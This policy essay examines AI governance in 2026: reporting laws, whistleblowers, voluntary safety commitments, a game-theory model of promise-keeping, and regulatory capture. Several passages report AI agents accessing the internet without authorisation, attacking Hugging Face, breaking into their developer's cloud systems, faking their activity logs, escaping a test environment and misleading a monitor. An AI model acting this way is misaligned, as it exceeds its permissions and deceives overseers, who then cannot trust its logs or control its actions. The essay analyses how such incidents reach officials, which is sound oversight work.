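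It is harder to establish who told the government. A White House official said that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, had been briefed on OpenAI's disclosure, but that doesn't show whether officials heard before the public did. Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it had shared information with law enforcement or any government agency, and Casar (2026) complains that its reply named none. Casar was not a neutral reader, since he is a sponsor of the superintelligence ban, but his question was simple. A statement by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats shows that when committee members asked for their own briefing, they relied on "public reporting" for their account of the attack.

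### Why the reporting laws stayed silent

California's 15-day reporting rule did not apply to the attack on Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a state official, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference, because New York, like Illinois, defines a critical safety incident the same way California does.

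Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of the law's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and only if the incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer would have to investigate thoroughly to know whether the incident met all these conditions, but reporting laws are supposed to get such information to officials.

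In July, it was unclear whether OpenAI's agents had deceived anyone. By the end of August, outside investigators had found that agents faked parts of their activity logs, which makes the case for deception much stronger. Whether the incident meets the law's requirement of a higher catastrophic risk is still open to argument, so a company's lawyers could reasonably advise against reporting it. One of the year's most important warnings about AI would then still have gone unreported under the law. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

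Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in dangerous fields and security failures, even when nobody has been hurt. Existing laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, so officials would also need the power to investigate. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, had already proposed that developers report near misses. An obvious example would have been the first time an agent accessed the internet without authorisation, on 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The effect of a report would have depended on who received it. Kolt and colleagues want recipients that can protect secrets, understand the technical details, act on them and stay independent, and few agencies meet all four conditions.

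OpenAI gave outside investigators access after the attack, but on its own terms. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on its premises for six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They examined events from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own cloud systems. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards or response had worked. They produced the best outside account of what the agents did, but a regulator can't use it to judge whether OpenAI's managers acted responsibly.

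Fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI for details in August, and Alabama's issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. California's attorney general also announced an investigation. Senator Josh Hawley opened a Senate investigation and accused OpenAI of leaving important details out of its technical report, CyberScoop reported. A subpoena is much stronger than a letter because a court can enforce it. But these investigators knew what to ask about only because Hugging Face and OpenAI had spoken publicly, so the same powers would have been useless in June, before those disclosures.

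### Employees and inspectors

Employees can tell officials about problems that no test or report covers. People inside OpenAI saw the first unauthorised internet access about seven weeks before the public heard of any attack. California protects whistleblowers who work on the most serious risks and requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for concerns. New York's law has no equivalent, according to Kwon and Casper. Even protected employees have to recognise that an odd result matters and be willing to risk their career by reporting it.

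A dispute in October showed how uncertain that risk is. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said that an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three reject this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

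Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. A company with valuable secrets needs rules about who may share them, and a safety researcher can break such a rule with good intentions. But the researchers also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because colleagues who don't know exactly what was forbidden will probably hold back even when they are allowed to speak. California's law might not help them either, because it protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and METR is none of these.

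Clear permission in advance would reduce the danger. After its own incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement that gives METR eight weeks of access, which the two can extend, and lets employees share confidential information with METR's investigators. METR may also read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. These terms are much more generous than those OpenAI set for its investigation, but Anthropic chose them, and another developer could refuse. According to The Decoder, METR has also proposed that companies log every case of serious misbehaviour by their agents and let independent investigators look for the causes of the worst cases.

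A government could make such access permanent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants who can see monitoring data in real time, and aviation authorities inspect new aircraft technology before it carries passengers. An inspector at OpenAI in late May could have asked why a model was using the internet without permission, and told officials the answer without risking being fired by the company. An inspector on the premises can discover which questions to ask, which would address the weakness that Kwon and Casper find in on-request powers.

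An inspector in the building could still miss a problem, however. OpenAI's own staff saw the alert in June and let the tests continue. There is also a huge amount of material to review. When Anthropic widened its search, it scanned about 481 million transcripts, and a first filter picked out 9.2 million for closer review by Claude. A person reading one of those every minute, without sleeping, would need more than 17 years.

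Government inspectors would also need AI tools, but they should be wary of relying on the developer's own, since Mythos 5's reasoning could mislead one of Anthropic's monitors. They could start with simpler evidence, such as the unusual network traffic through which the British institute caught its agent. An inspector doesn't need to understand a model's reasoning to check whether a supposedly isolated computer is sending data to the internet.

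## Whether companies keep voluntary promises

Outside investigators worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 with permission, which the companies can withdraw. Supporters of voluntary cooperation expect concern for reputation to make developers keep their promises, while critics expect developers to break them once a rival could get ahead. Companies have made promises to governments about frontier AI since 2023, so there is a record to examine.

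### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 President Biden's White House announced eight commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to:

- test models before release for dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, with help from outsiders
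- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
- publish what their models can and can't do, and what they are suitable for
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

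The companies said they would follow these commitments until laws on the same subjects took effect, but the White House set up no way to check whether they did. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, later scored all 16 companies. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal its weights. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

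The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 24, Google with 23 and Microsoft with 22. Amazon and Meta each had 20, and Apple had 4.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored nothing. Only Anthropic described a programme against insider threats. The second-lowest average was 34 percent, for rewarding people who report flaws, which is odd because companies that offer such rewards have good reason to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing private information with the government, through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The highest average, 92 percent for labelling AI-generated sound and images, is misleading because half of the companies made no models of that kind, and most of those got the points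 automatically.

A company may have kept its promise even where this study scored it zero. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company with excellent security may sensibly keep quiet about it. But for each indicator on model weight security, at least one company met it publicly, so the others could probably have said more without helping thieves.

The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the promise. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The average of 53 percent is therefore best read as the share of promises that companies could show some public evidence of keeping.

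It is harder to tell whether the promises changed anything. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, some companies mainly promised to do what they were already doing. Such a promise still has some value, because publishing it makes it more embarrassing to stop, but it is weak evidence of how a company behaves when keeping a promise would hurt its business.

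Wang and colleagues recommend writing narrower promises for specific parts of the industry and specifying what would count as proof of compliance. They also suggest that companies report after six months on what they did for each commitment. Such a report would have been easy for the signatories to produce in 2023. The White House Accord of 2026 doesn't require one either.

### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

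The next set of promises was more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included Zhipu AI from China, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next major summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to name the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how it would stay below that point. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below its own threshold.

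Because the promise had a date and required a public document, outsiders could easily check whether companies had kept that part of it. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR had counted published policies from 12 of the 20 signatories. xAI released only a draft in time for the summit, missed its own May deadline for the final version, and published it in August. Most of the leading American developers did publish policies, which gave governments something they could use. California and the EU have since made safety frameworks a legal matter for the largest developers.

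The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to test, because the company itself decides whether its model is dangerous. If it wrongly decides the model is safe, the public sees only an ordinary product launch.

Companies have also interpreted their promises narrowly. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without the safety report that normally accompanies a new model, and published a short one about three weeks later. It called the first release experimental, but the label made no difference to the risk for people who could already use the model. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise, while Google said it was meeting its commitments. Both positions were arguable because the Seoul text doesn't say how soon after a release the report is due.

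### Rewriting the promise

A company can change a voluntary safety policy instead of breaking it. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which sets its safeguards for dangerous abilities. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

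OpenAI's reasoning has some merit, because withholding a model that helps with cyberattacks prevents less harm once a rival has already given everyone a similar one. But the clause also lets the least careful developer loosen the rules for everyone else. If several companies adopted similar clauses, one reckless release could weaken the rules at all of them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training on its own, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". The new policy promised regular risk reports. It still provided for a delay if Anthropic's leaders judged both that the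 company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Critics of voluntary promises had predicted something close to this. Anthropic, the developer best known for caution, dropped its firmest promise before that promise had forced it to stop, and cited competition as the reason. In its favour, Anthropic made the change openly and explained it, so anyone who read the new policy could see that the promise no longer applied.

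Promises that companies never formally withdraw can be harder to track. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI, over four years. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024. Citing people familiar with the matter, *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to that share. Outsiders could not have noticed earlier because only OpenAI knew how it allocated its chips.

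### How likely a breach must be to come out

A repeated game, in which the same players face the same choice many times, helps show when a promise can survive. Suppose two developers have each promised to spend an extra month testing every new model, and each earns 3 per period while both keep the promise. A developer that secretly breaks it earns 5 because it reaches customers first. Once someone sees a breach, the arrangement collapses and both earn 1 in every later period. Each developer values earnings in the next period at 0.8 times the same earnings now.

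Keeping the promise for ever is therefore worth

3 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.8² × 3 + … = 3 / (1 − 0.8) = 15.

Let *p* be the chance that someone sees a breach in any one period, and *V* the value of breaking the promise until that happens. The cheating developer earns 5 now. In the next period it either faces the collapse, which is worth 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 from then on, or is back where it started:

*V* = 5 + 0.8 × [5*p* + (1 − *p*)*V*], so *V* = (5 + 4*p*) / (0.2 + 0.8*p*).

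| Chance per period that someone sees a breach | Value of breaking the promise | Value of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.0 | 15 |
| 10% | 19.3 | 15 |
| 25% | 15.0 | 15 |
| 50% | 11.7 | 15 |
| 100% | 9.0 | 15 |

A company gains by breaking its promise unless a breach has at least a 25 percent chance of being detected in each period. The punishment is severe because it lasts forever, but it does not deter companies if breaches stay hidden.

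A close race makes the promise harder to sustain. If a secret breach earns 7 instead of 5, the chance of detection needed to deter it doubles to 50 percent. The required chance also rises if developers care less about the future. When a breach earns 5, a developer that values the next period at 0.6 instead of 0.8 keeps its word only if the chance of detection is at least 67 percent. If it values the next period at less than 0.5, even certain detection isn't enough. A chief executive who believes the coming year will decide who wins in AI might well give the future this little weight. The critics are right about when promises are weakest, though supporters can reply that better monitoring would make them stronger.

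The model is much simpler than the real race, which has more than two developers, some of which have promised nothing. Punishing a breach forever would also hurt the company that kept its word, so the two might soon agree to start again, and a company that expects forgiveness has less to fear from breaking its promise. A company could also mistake a rival's product launch for a breach, even though the launch complied with the promise, and abandon its own promise in response.

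Reputation among employees may do more to make companies keep their promises than the model implies. Amodei writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. In the model, this would raise the value of keeping a promise. But companies may copy the practices that most attract recruits, which aren't necessarily the ones that most reduce risk.

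The model also assumes that companies cheat in secret and suffer if they are caught. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their policies in public, which made discovery certain, and neither change ended cooperation across the industry. If a company can revise a promise with little consequence, the promise needs other support, such as a notice period or a duty to justify the change to a regulator. The model's payoffs also include only the developers' earnings, but two companies could keep a promise for years that was too weak to protect anyone else.

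### From slowdown pledges to actual delays

The slowdown pledges of September 2026 tested some of this. On the night that Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed a slower pace, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. According to Berkowitz, Sacks wrote that if they didn't, people would know their endorsement was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

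The pledge to slow down was too vague to verify. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, and that progress would "still seem fast", but he did not say how fast. Nobody can tell whether a company has slowed down without knowing how quickly it would otherwise have moved. The promise of embedded evaluators was much clearer. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman called it a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same.

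| Step | Position by early December 2026 | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic gives evaluators lasting access | METR's team started by mid-October | METR's published findings, with redactions |
| OpenAI gives evaluators similar access | Altman promised it in September | Whether OpenAI names an evaluator and describes its access |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Training resumed by 24 October | OpenAI's own account |
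| Anthropic delays training its next model | Delay due to last until at least January | Anthropic's own account and, later, the release date |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Announced on 30 November | Little, without access to the company's systems |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August, before the September pledges, that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company had overhauled its security and resumed training by 24 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Jakarta Post, 2026), so the second pause lasted less than eight weeks.

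Both pauses followed security failures. They are good evidence that OpenAI will stop expensive work to fix a serious problem of its own, but weaker evidence that it would accept a delay merely because it had promised one. Altman had told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that agreement could be difficult. The same report said that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A pause in training can free chips for paying customers, so its length is a poor measure of how much a company has given up. There is no evidence, however, that OpenAI paused in order to free chips.

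Anthropic's delay is a better test, because Amodei said that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The delay applies to pre-training, the first stage, so Anthropic can still improve and sell its existing models. Lotz also describes the company as at the forefront of AI development, so the delay fits its February policy, which reserved such restraint for when it was ahead. A delay while Anthropic was behind would be more reassuring.

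Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions. That seems a fair summary of the record, so an official deciding whether to rely on Anthropic's next promise can't judge it by the last one alone.

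By Sacks's own test, both companies acted without waiting for a law. But they slowed down by only weeks, and the public has to take their word for most of what they did.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

Anthropic quickly carried out its clearest promise. On 15 October, about a month after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators. METR had six people in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, cautioned that evaluators need expertise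 and repeatable tests as well as access.

METR published its first major report under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on 5 November 2026. The report examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which bears directly on whether anyone can limit recursive self-improvement. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

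The agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and METR listed the important evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers know how much is missing, which is considerably better than undisclosed redactions, but they still can't judge the conclusions for themselves. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it meant. A second outside opinion would be most useful for evidence like this.

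Gyges (2026) argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR could not be one. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. He also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

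The objection about authority is the strongest, because it would apply equally to a larger evaluator with no friends in the industry. METR's social ties are a real conflict of interest, although its openness about the redactions counts somewhat in its favour. Six people can't monitor everything a frontier developer does, but they could check a simple promise. Finding out whether a large training run has started is far easier than finding every flaw in a model.

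Confidentiality makes even that check difficult. Anthropic says it can't publicly share information about computing power and training because it is commercially sensitive, but that information would show whether the company had kept to its promised delay. In the repeated game, a rival must be able to learn of a breach, but Anthropic's redactions are meant to keep information from rivals.

An evaluator could protect a company's confidential information by publishing only a yes or no. For example, METR could confirm each month that Anthropic had not begun pre-training its next model, without revealing how many chips the company had reserved or what data it planned to use. If an evaluator inside OpenAI published a similar statement about that company, each developer could check that the other was waiting. This would work only if neither company had the right to redact the answer or remove the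 evaluator for giving it. The companies could write that into their contracts now, before either has broken its commitment and has a reason to hide it.

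## Whether dialogue informs regulators or captures them

Officials who want to learn what a developer knows usually have to stay on good terms with it. When an engineer explains why a proposed safety test is useless, the company can also suggest another test it expects to pass. Supporters of cooperation think officials can use the explanation and ignore the suggestion. Critics expect officials to see the problem as the company does after enough of these meetings.

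### What counts as capture

The modern theory of regulatory capture began with a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler. He focused on established firms that get the state to keep out their competitors, for instance through a licence that newcomers struggle to obtain. Later scholars extended the theory to firms that get rules weakened or left unenforced. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) covers both cases by defining capture as industry influence on policymakers that results in policy harmful to the public interest.

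A company that talks officials out of a useless test has influenced them, but the public loses nothing, so this isn't capture. It also isn't capture when a president chooses light rules for his own reasons, even if the industry welcomes them. Capture is harder to identify when people disagree about what the public interest is. In 17 interviews, Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, and the experts named 14 different goals.

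A company is also hard to judge when it asks for a rule that would benefit the public and be expensive for its rivals. In an invented example, a large developer asks for a law requiring every new AI model to pass an outside test that costs $10 million. The developer releases five models a year, so it would pay $50 million, or 0.5% of its $10 billion annual revenue. A start-up with one small model and revenue of $40 million would pay a quarter of its revenue and might well close. Each year the tests would prevent $300 million of harm from the large developer's models and $2 million from the start-up's.

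The law seems worthwhile, since it prevents $302 million of harm at a cost of $60 million, leaving the public $242 million better off. But a law that exempted the start-up would prevent $300 million of harm at a cost of $50 million, leaving the public $250 million better off even before counting the benefits of competition. If the developer supports the exemption, its request looks like honest advice, but if it lobbies against the exemption, it is asking for a worse law that removes a rival.

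If the start-up's model were dangerous enough that testing it would prevent $100 million of harm, exempting it would be a mistake, but the government could pay for the test. An official can look for a version of the rule that protects people equally well and does less damage to competition, and see whether the developer fights it, without having to guess the developer's motives. If no such version exists, the rule is good policy even if the developer proposed it purely to make money.

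### How companies gain influence

Frontier AI has all three conditions that Dickinson says make an industry prone to capture: fast innovation, regulators who know less than the companies, and resources concentrated in a few firms.

Lobbying is the most familiar route to influence. Much of it takes place at private meetings and dinners. An expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said elected officials feel they "kind of have to meet with" lobbyists. Campaign money gives politicians reason to listen, and to worry that a donor will pay for their opponent's advertisements.

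An official who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason not to annoy it while in office. Two of the experts independently brought up Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who later worked with the developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted Mistral. Another expert expected many such moves in AI, as in nuclear energy in the 1950s, because most people who understand the technology have ties to the industry.

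Companies can also pay for technical staff in government offices that can't afford them. One expert said extra technical expertise sometimes makes congressional offices less likely to choose the most extreme kinds of regulation. That could mean the staff spotted bad ideas, or that they brought the industry's assumptions with them. Telling which would require examining the proposals the offices dropped.

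A company that sets the agenda may not need to win the argument, because it can present regulation as a choice between safety and beating China, or move a discussion of people's rights into technical details where it has all the figures. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar complaint about the warnings of September 2026, telling the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was again drawing attention away from existing dangers, such as the use of AI to kill people in war (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). The warnings could still be correct, since her complaint is about priorities.

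Finally, a company can control information by publicising its successes and keeping quiet about its failures. This route is the most likely to look like honest advice, because every statement may be true. An official can ask for the data behind a claim, including the tests that went badly, and check whether the company ever volunteers information that costs it money. If the company refuses to share the data, its claim may still be right, but the official has no good reason to rely on that claim.

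### What interviews and news reports can show

Wei and colleagues held their interviews in January and February 2024, so their study gives a baseline from before most of today's laws. They spoke to congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None of the interviewees then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Wei and colleagues showed the experts a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

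Experts named agenda-setting as a way industry influences policy in 15 of the 17 interviews, and lobbying and other direct advocacy in 13. Influence through academic research came up in 10 and control of information in 9. Only four experts considered donations and gifts important at the time. Most did not think industry had captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence it had. The majority feared weak rules or none, and only three talked about companies using rules against competitors.

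Interviews are a good way to learn about private meetings that leave no public record. But these counts show only how many experts thought of a route, though the table may have prompted some of them. They don't show how often companies used that route or whether it changed a policy. The researchers also chose interviewees partly through their own contacts, and the companies might have described some of the meetings very differently.

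In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to hype and the funding of research, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They chose 25 of the articles at random from a collection their own group had built while studying the problem. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act.

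The team found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles contained none. Forty-nine articles included an argument that the researchers regarded as a justification for capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation. Articles from around the Paris summit in early 2025 contained about three mechanisms each, compared with about two in earlier periods. The researchers found ten cases of prominent people moving between government and industry, and in four of these an official held a stake in a company while in office.

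Two people read each article separately. They chose the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44, and none of the same mechanisms for 35. They settled their differences by discussion and left out cases they could not agree on. The low initial agreement suggests that another team would produce a noticeably different count.

The results also varied widely by source. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the group's own collection but in only 3 percent of the Reuters reports. Companies lobby every week, and a reporter covering a summit rarely has reason to mention it, so the Reuters figure reflects news coverage more than it reflects lobbying. News reports are better evidence that a named official took a particular job than of how common such moves are.

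Birhane and colleagues also use "capture" more loosely than Wei and colleagues do. Their list includes breaking existing copyright or privacy law, which may be serious misconduct but needn't involve influencing a regulator. They say their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. The 249 instances can't establish that governments made worse rules because of the companies, although the paper's title refers to "government complicity". To show that, a researcher would have to follow a single rule through its drafts, find out who asked for each change and judge whether it harmed the public.

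### Lobbying and election money in 2026

American companies have to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Their lobbying spending in the first nine months of 2026 exceeded CAISI's annual budget.

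Older technology companies still each spend more on lobbying than the AI labs do. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company. In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, much the same as before. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the *Financial Times*. These totals include lobbying on other issues, such as data centres and chip exports, so only part of the money concerns safety rules.

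Much larger sums went into the congressional elections in November. Super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million of AI money on 68 seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also major donors. The rival network, Public First, favours stronger safeguards and gets substantial support from Anthropic.

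Earle (2026) reported in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group in that network. The company stipulated that its money must not go towards elections, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. That condition is weaker than it seems, because the group can use Anthropic's money for its policy campaigns and save other donors' money for elections.

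Anthropic's $40 million supports regulation, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, was wrong when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Officials can learn more from companies that disagree than from a united industry, since each side has a reason to point out what the other leaves out. But both sides still largely speak for people with a stake in AI companies. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry organisations had hired 85 percent of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

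AI money seems to have won few elections. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic congressional primary in June, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

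Besides winning elections, such spending serves to threaten legislators who might regulate the industry. Sledge describes AI super PACs as following a cryptocurrency group that built up an enormous fund in 2024 and used it to punish candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules. A state legislator thinking of writing an AI bill will have noticed what Bores faced. The threat is less frightening when AI is unpopular, which may be why, by Sledge's count in late October, the networks had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general election races.

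### Do developers want rules that keep rivals out?

On 30 November 2026 David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's latest plan for a federal law obvious regulatory capture. His reasoning was close to Stigler's. VandeHei and Allen quote him as writing that audits, risk assessments and resident evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and he argued that they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups generally gain from lighter rules, so his argument deserves the same scrutiny as Amodei's.

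Sacks's point about small custom models is his weaker one. Amodei's principles apply to frontier models, and a law with thresholds like California's would not affect a firm that adapts a small model to sort insurance claims. Sacks could fairly reply that legislators can lower the thresholds. Safety advocates already point out that small downloadable models are risky too, and if legislators acted on that concern, the businesses he has in mind would face the costs.

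A slowdown could do more to protect the leading developers. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have repeatedly said it could preserve those developers' advantage. The effect would depend on the design. A limit that applied only to the most capable model would let other developers catch up, while one that slowed every developer equally would preserve the gaps between them. Amodei's proposal to moderate progress across the whole industry is closer to the second design. Limits on AI could also lead to restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which some American companies use because they are cheap. Those companies would then have more reason to buy from Anthropic or OpenAI.

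Anthropic replies that it has called for regulation for several years, including when it was much smaller. Amodei says he wants a law because "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it". OpenAI points to its pauses in training as evidence that it takes safety seriously. The companies also have some independent support. Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, writes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. One expert in the 2024 interviews thought this motive made no sense when a training run costs a billion dollars, because the price already keeps newcomers out.

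A company can sincerely support a policy that it would also profit from. Gavin Baker, a technology investor who is wary of Amodei's proposals, thinks Amodei surely means what he says and that the proposals would also be good for Amodei's business. Officials can learn more from what a company supports when its safety arguments conflict with its interests.

| Evidence that would help | What a company trying to keep rivals out would probably do | Record by early December 2026 |
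|---|---|---|
| Its position on exemptions for small firms | Oppose them | Anthropic supported several state laws; those of California and New York spare small firms the main duties |
| Costs it accepts without waiting for rivals | Avoid them | Anthropic delayed training its next model by about six weeks; OpenAI's pauses followed security failures |
| Its position on measures that would help its business | Include them in its safety plan | OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws; Anthropic wants tighter chip export controls |
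| What it asks for in private | Ask for less than it does in public | Mostly unknown |

A company's support for an exemption is weak evidence that it is sincere, because a self-interested company might also back one to seem reasonable. Suppose an official thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or self-interested. If a sincere company would support the exemption 80 percent of the time and a self-interested one 50 percent, the company's support raises the chance that it is sincere to only 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 62 percent. If the company instead accepts an expensive delay, which a sincere company would do 50 percent of the time and a self-interested one 10 percent, the chance rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 percent. These probabilities are invented, but they show why an expensive action should persuade an official more than a popular position does.

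The best evidence that a developer wants limits on itself, and not only on its rivals, would be its acceptance of a rule that binds it alone. California's law allows this because it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A developer could publish an unusually strict framework, and the state could then fine it for breaking rules that none of its rivals had to follow. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction in February 2026, a month after the law took effect, when it dropped its promise to pause training. That fits its argument that only universal rules work, but a company that wanted limits mainly on others would do the same.

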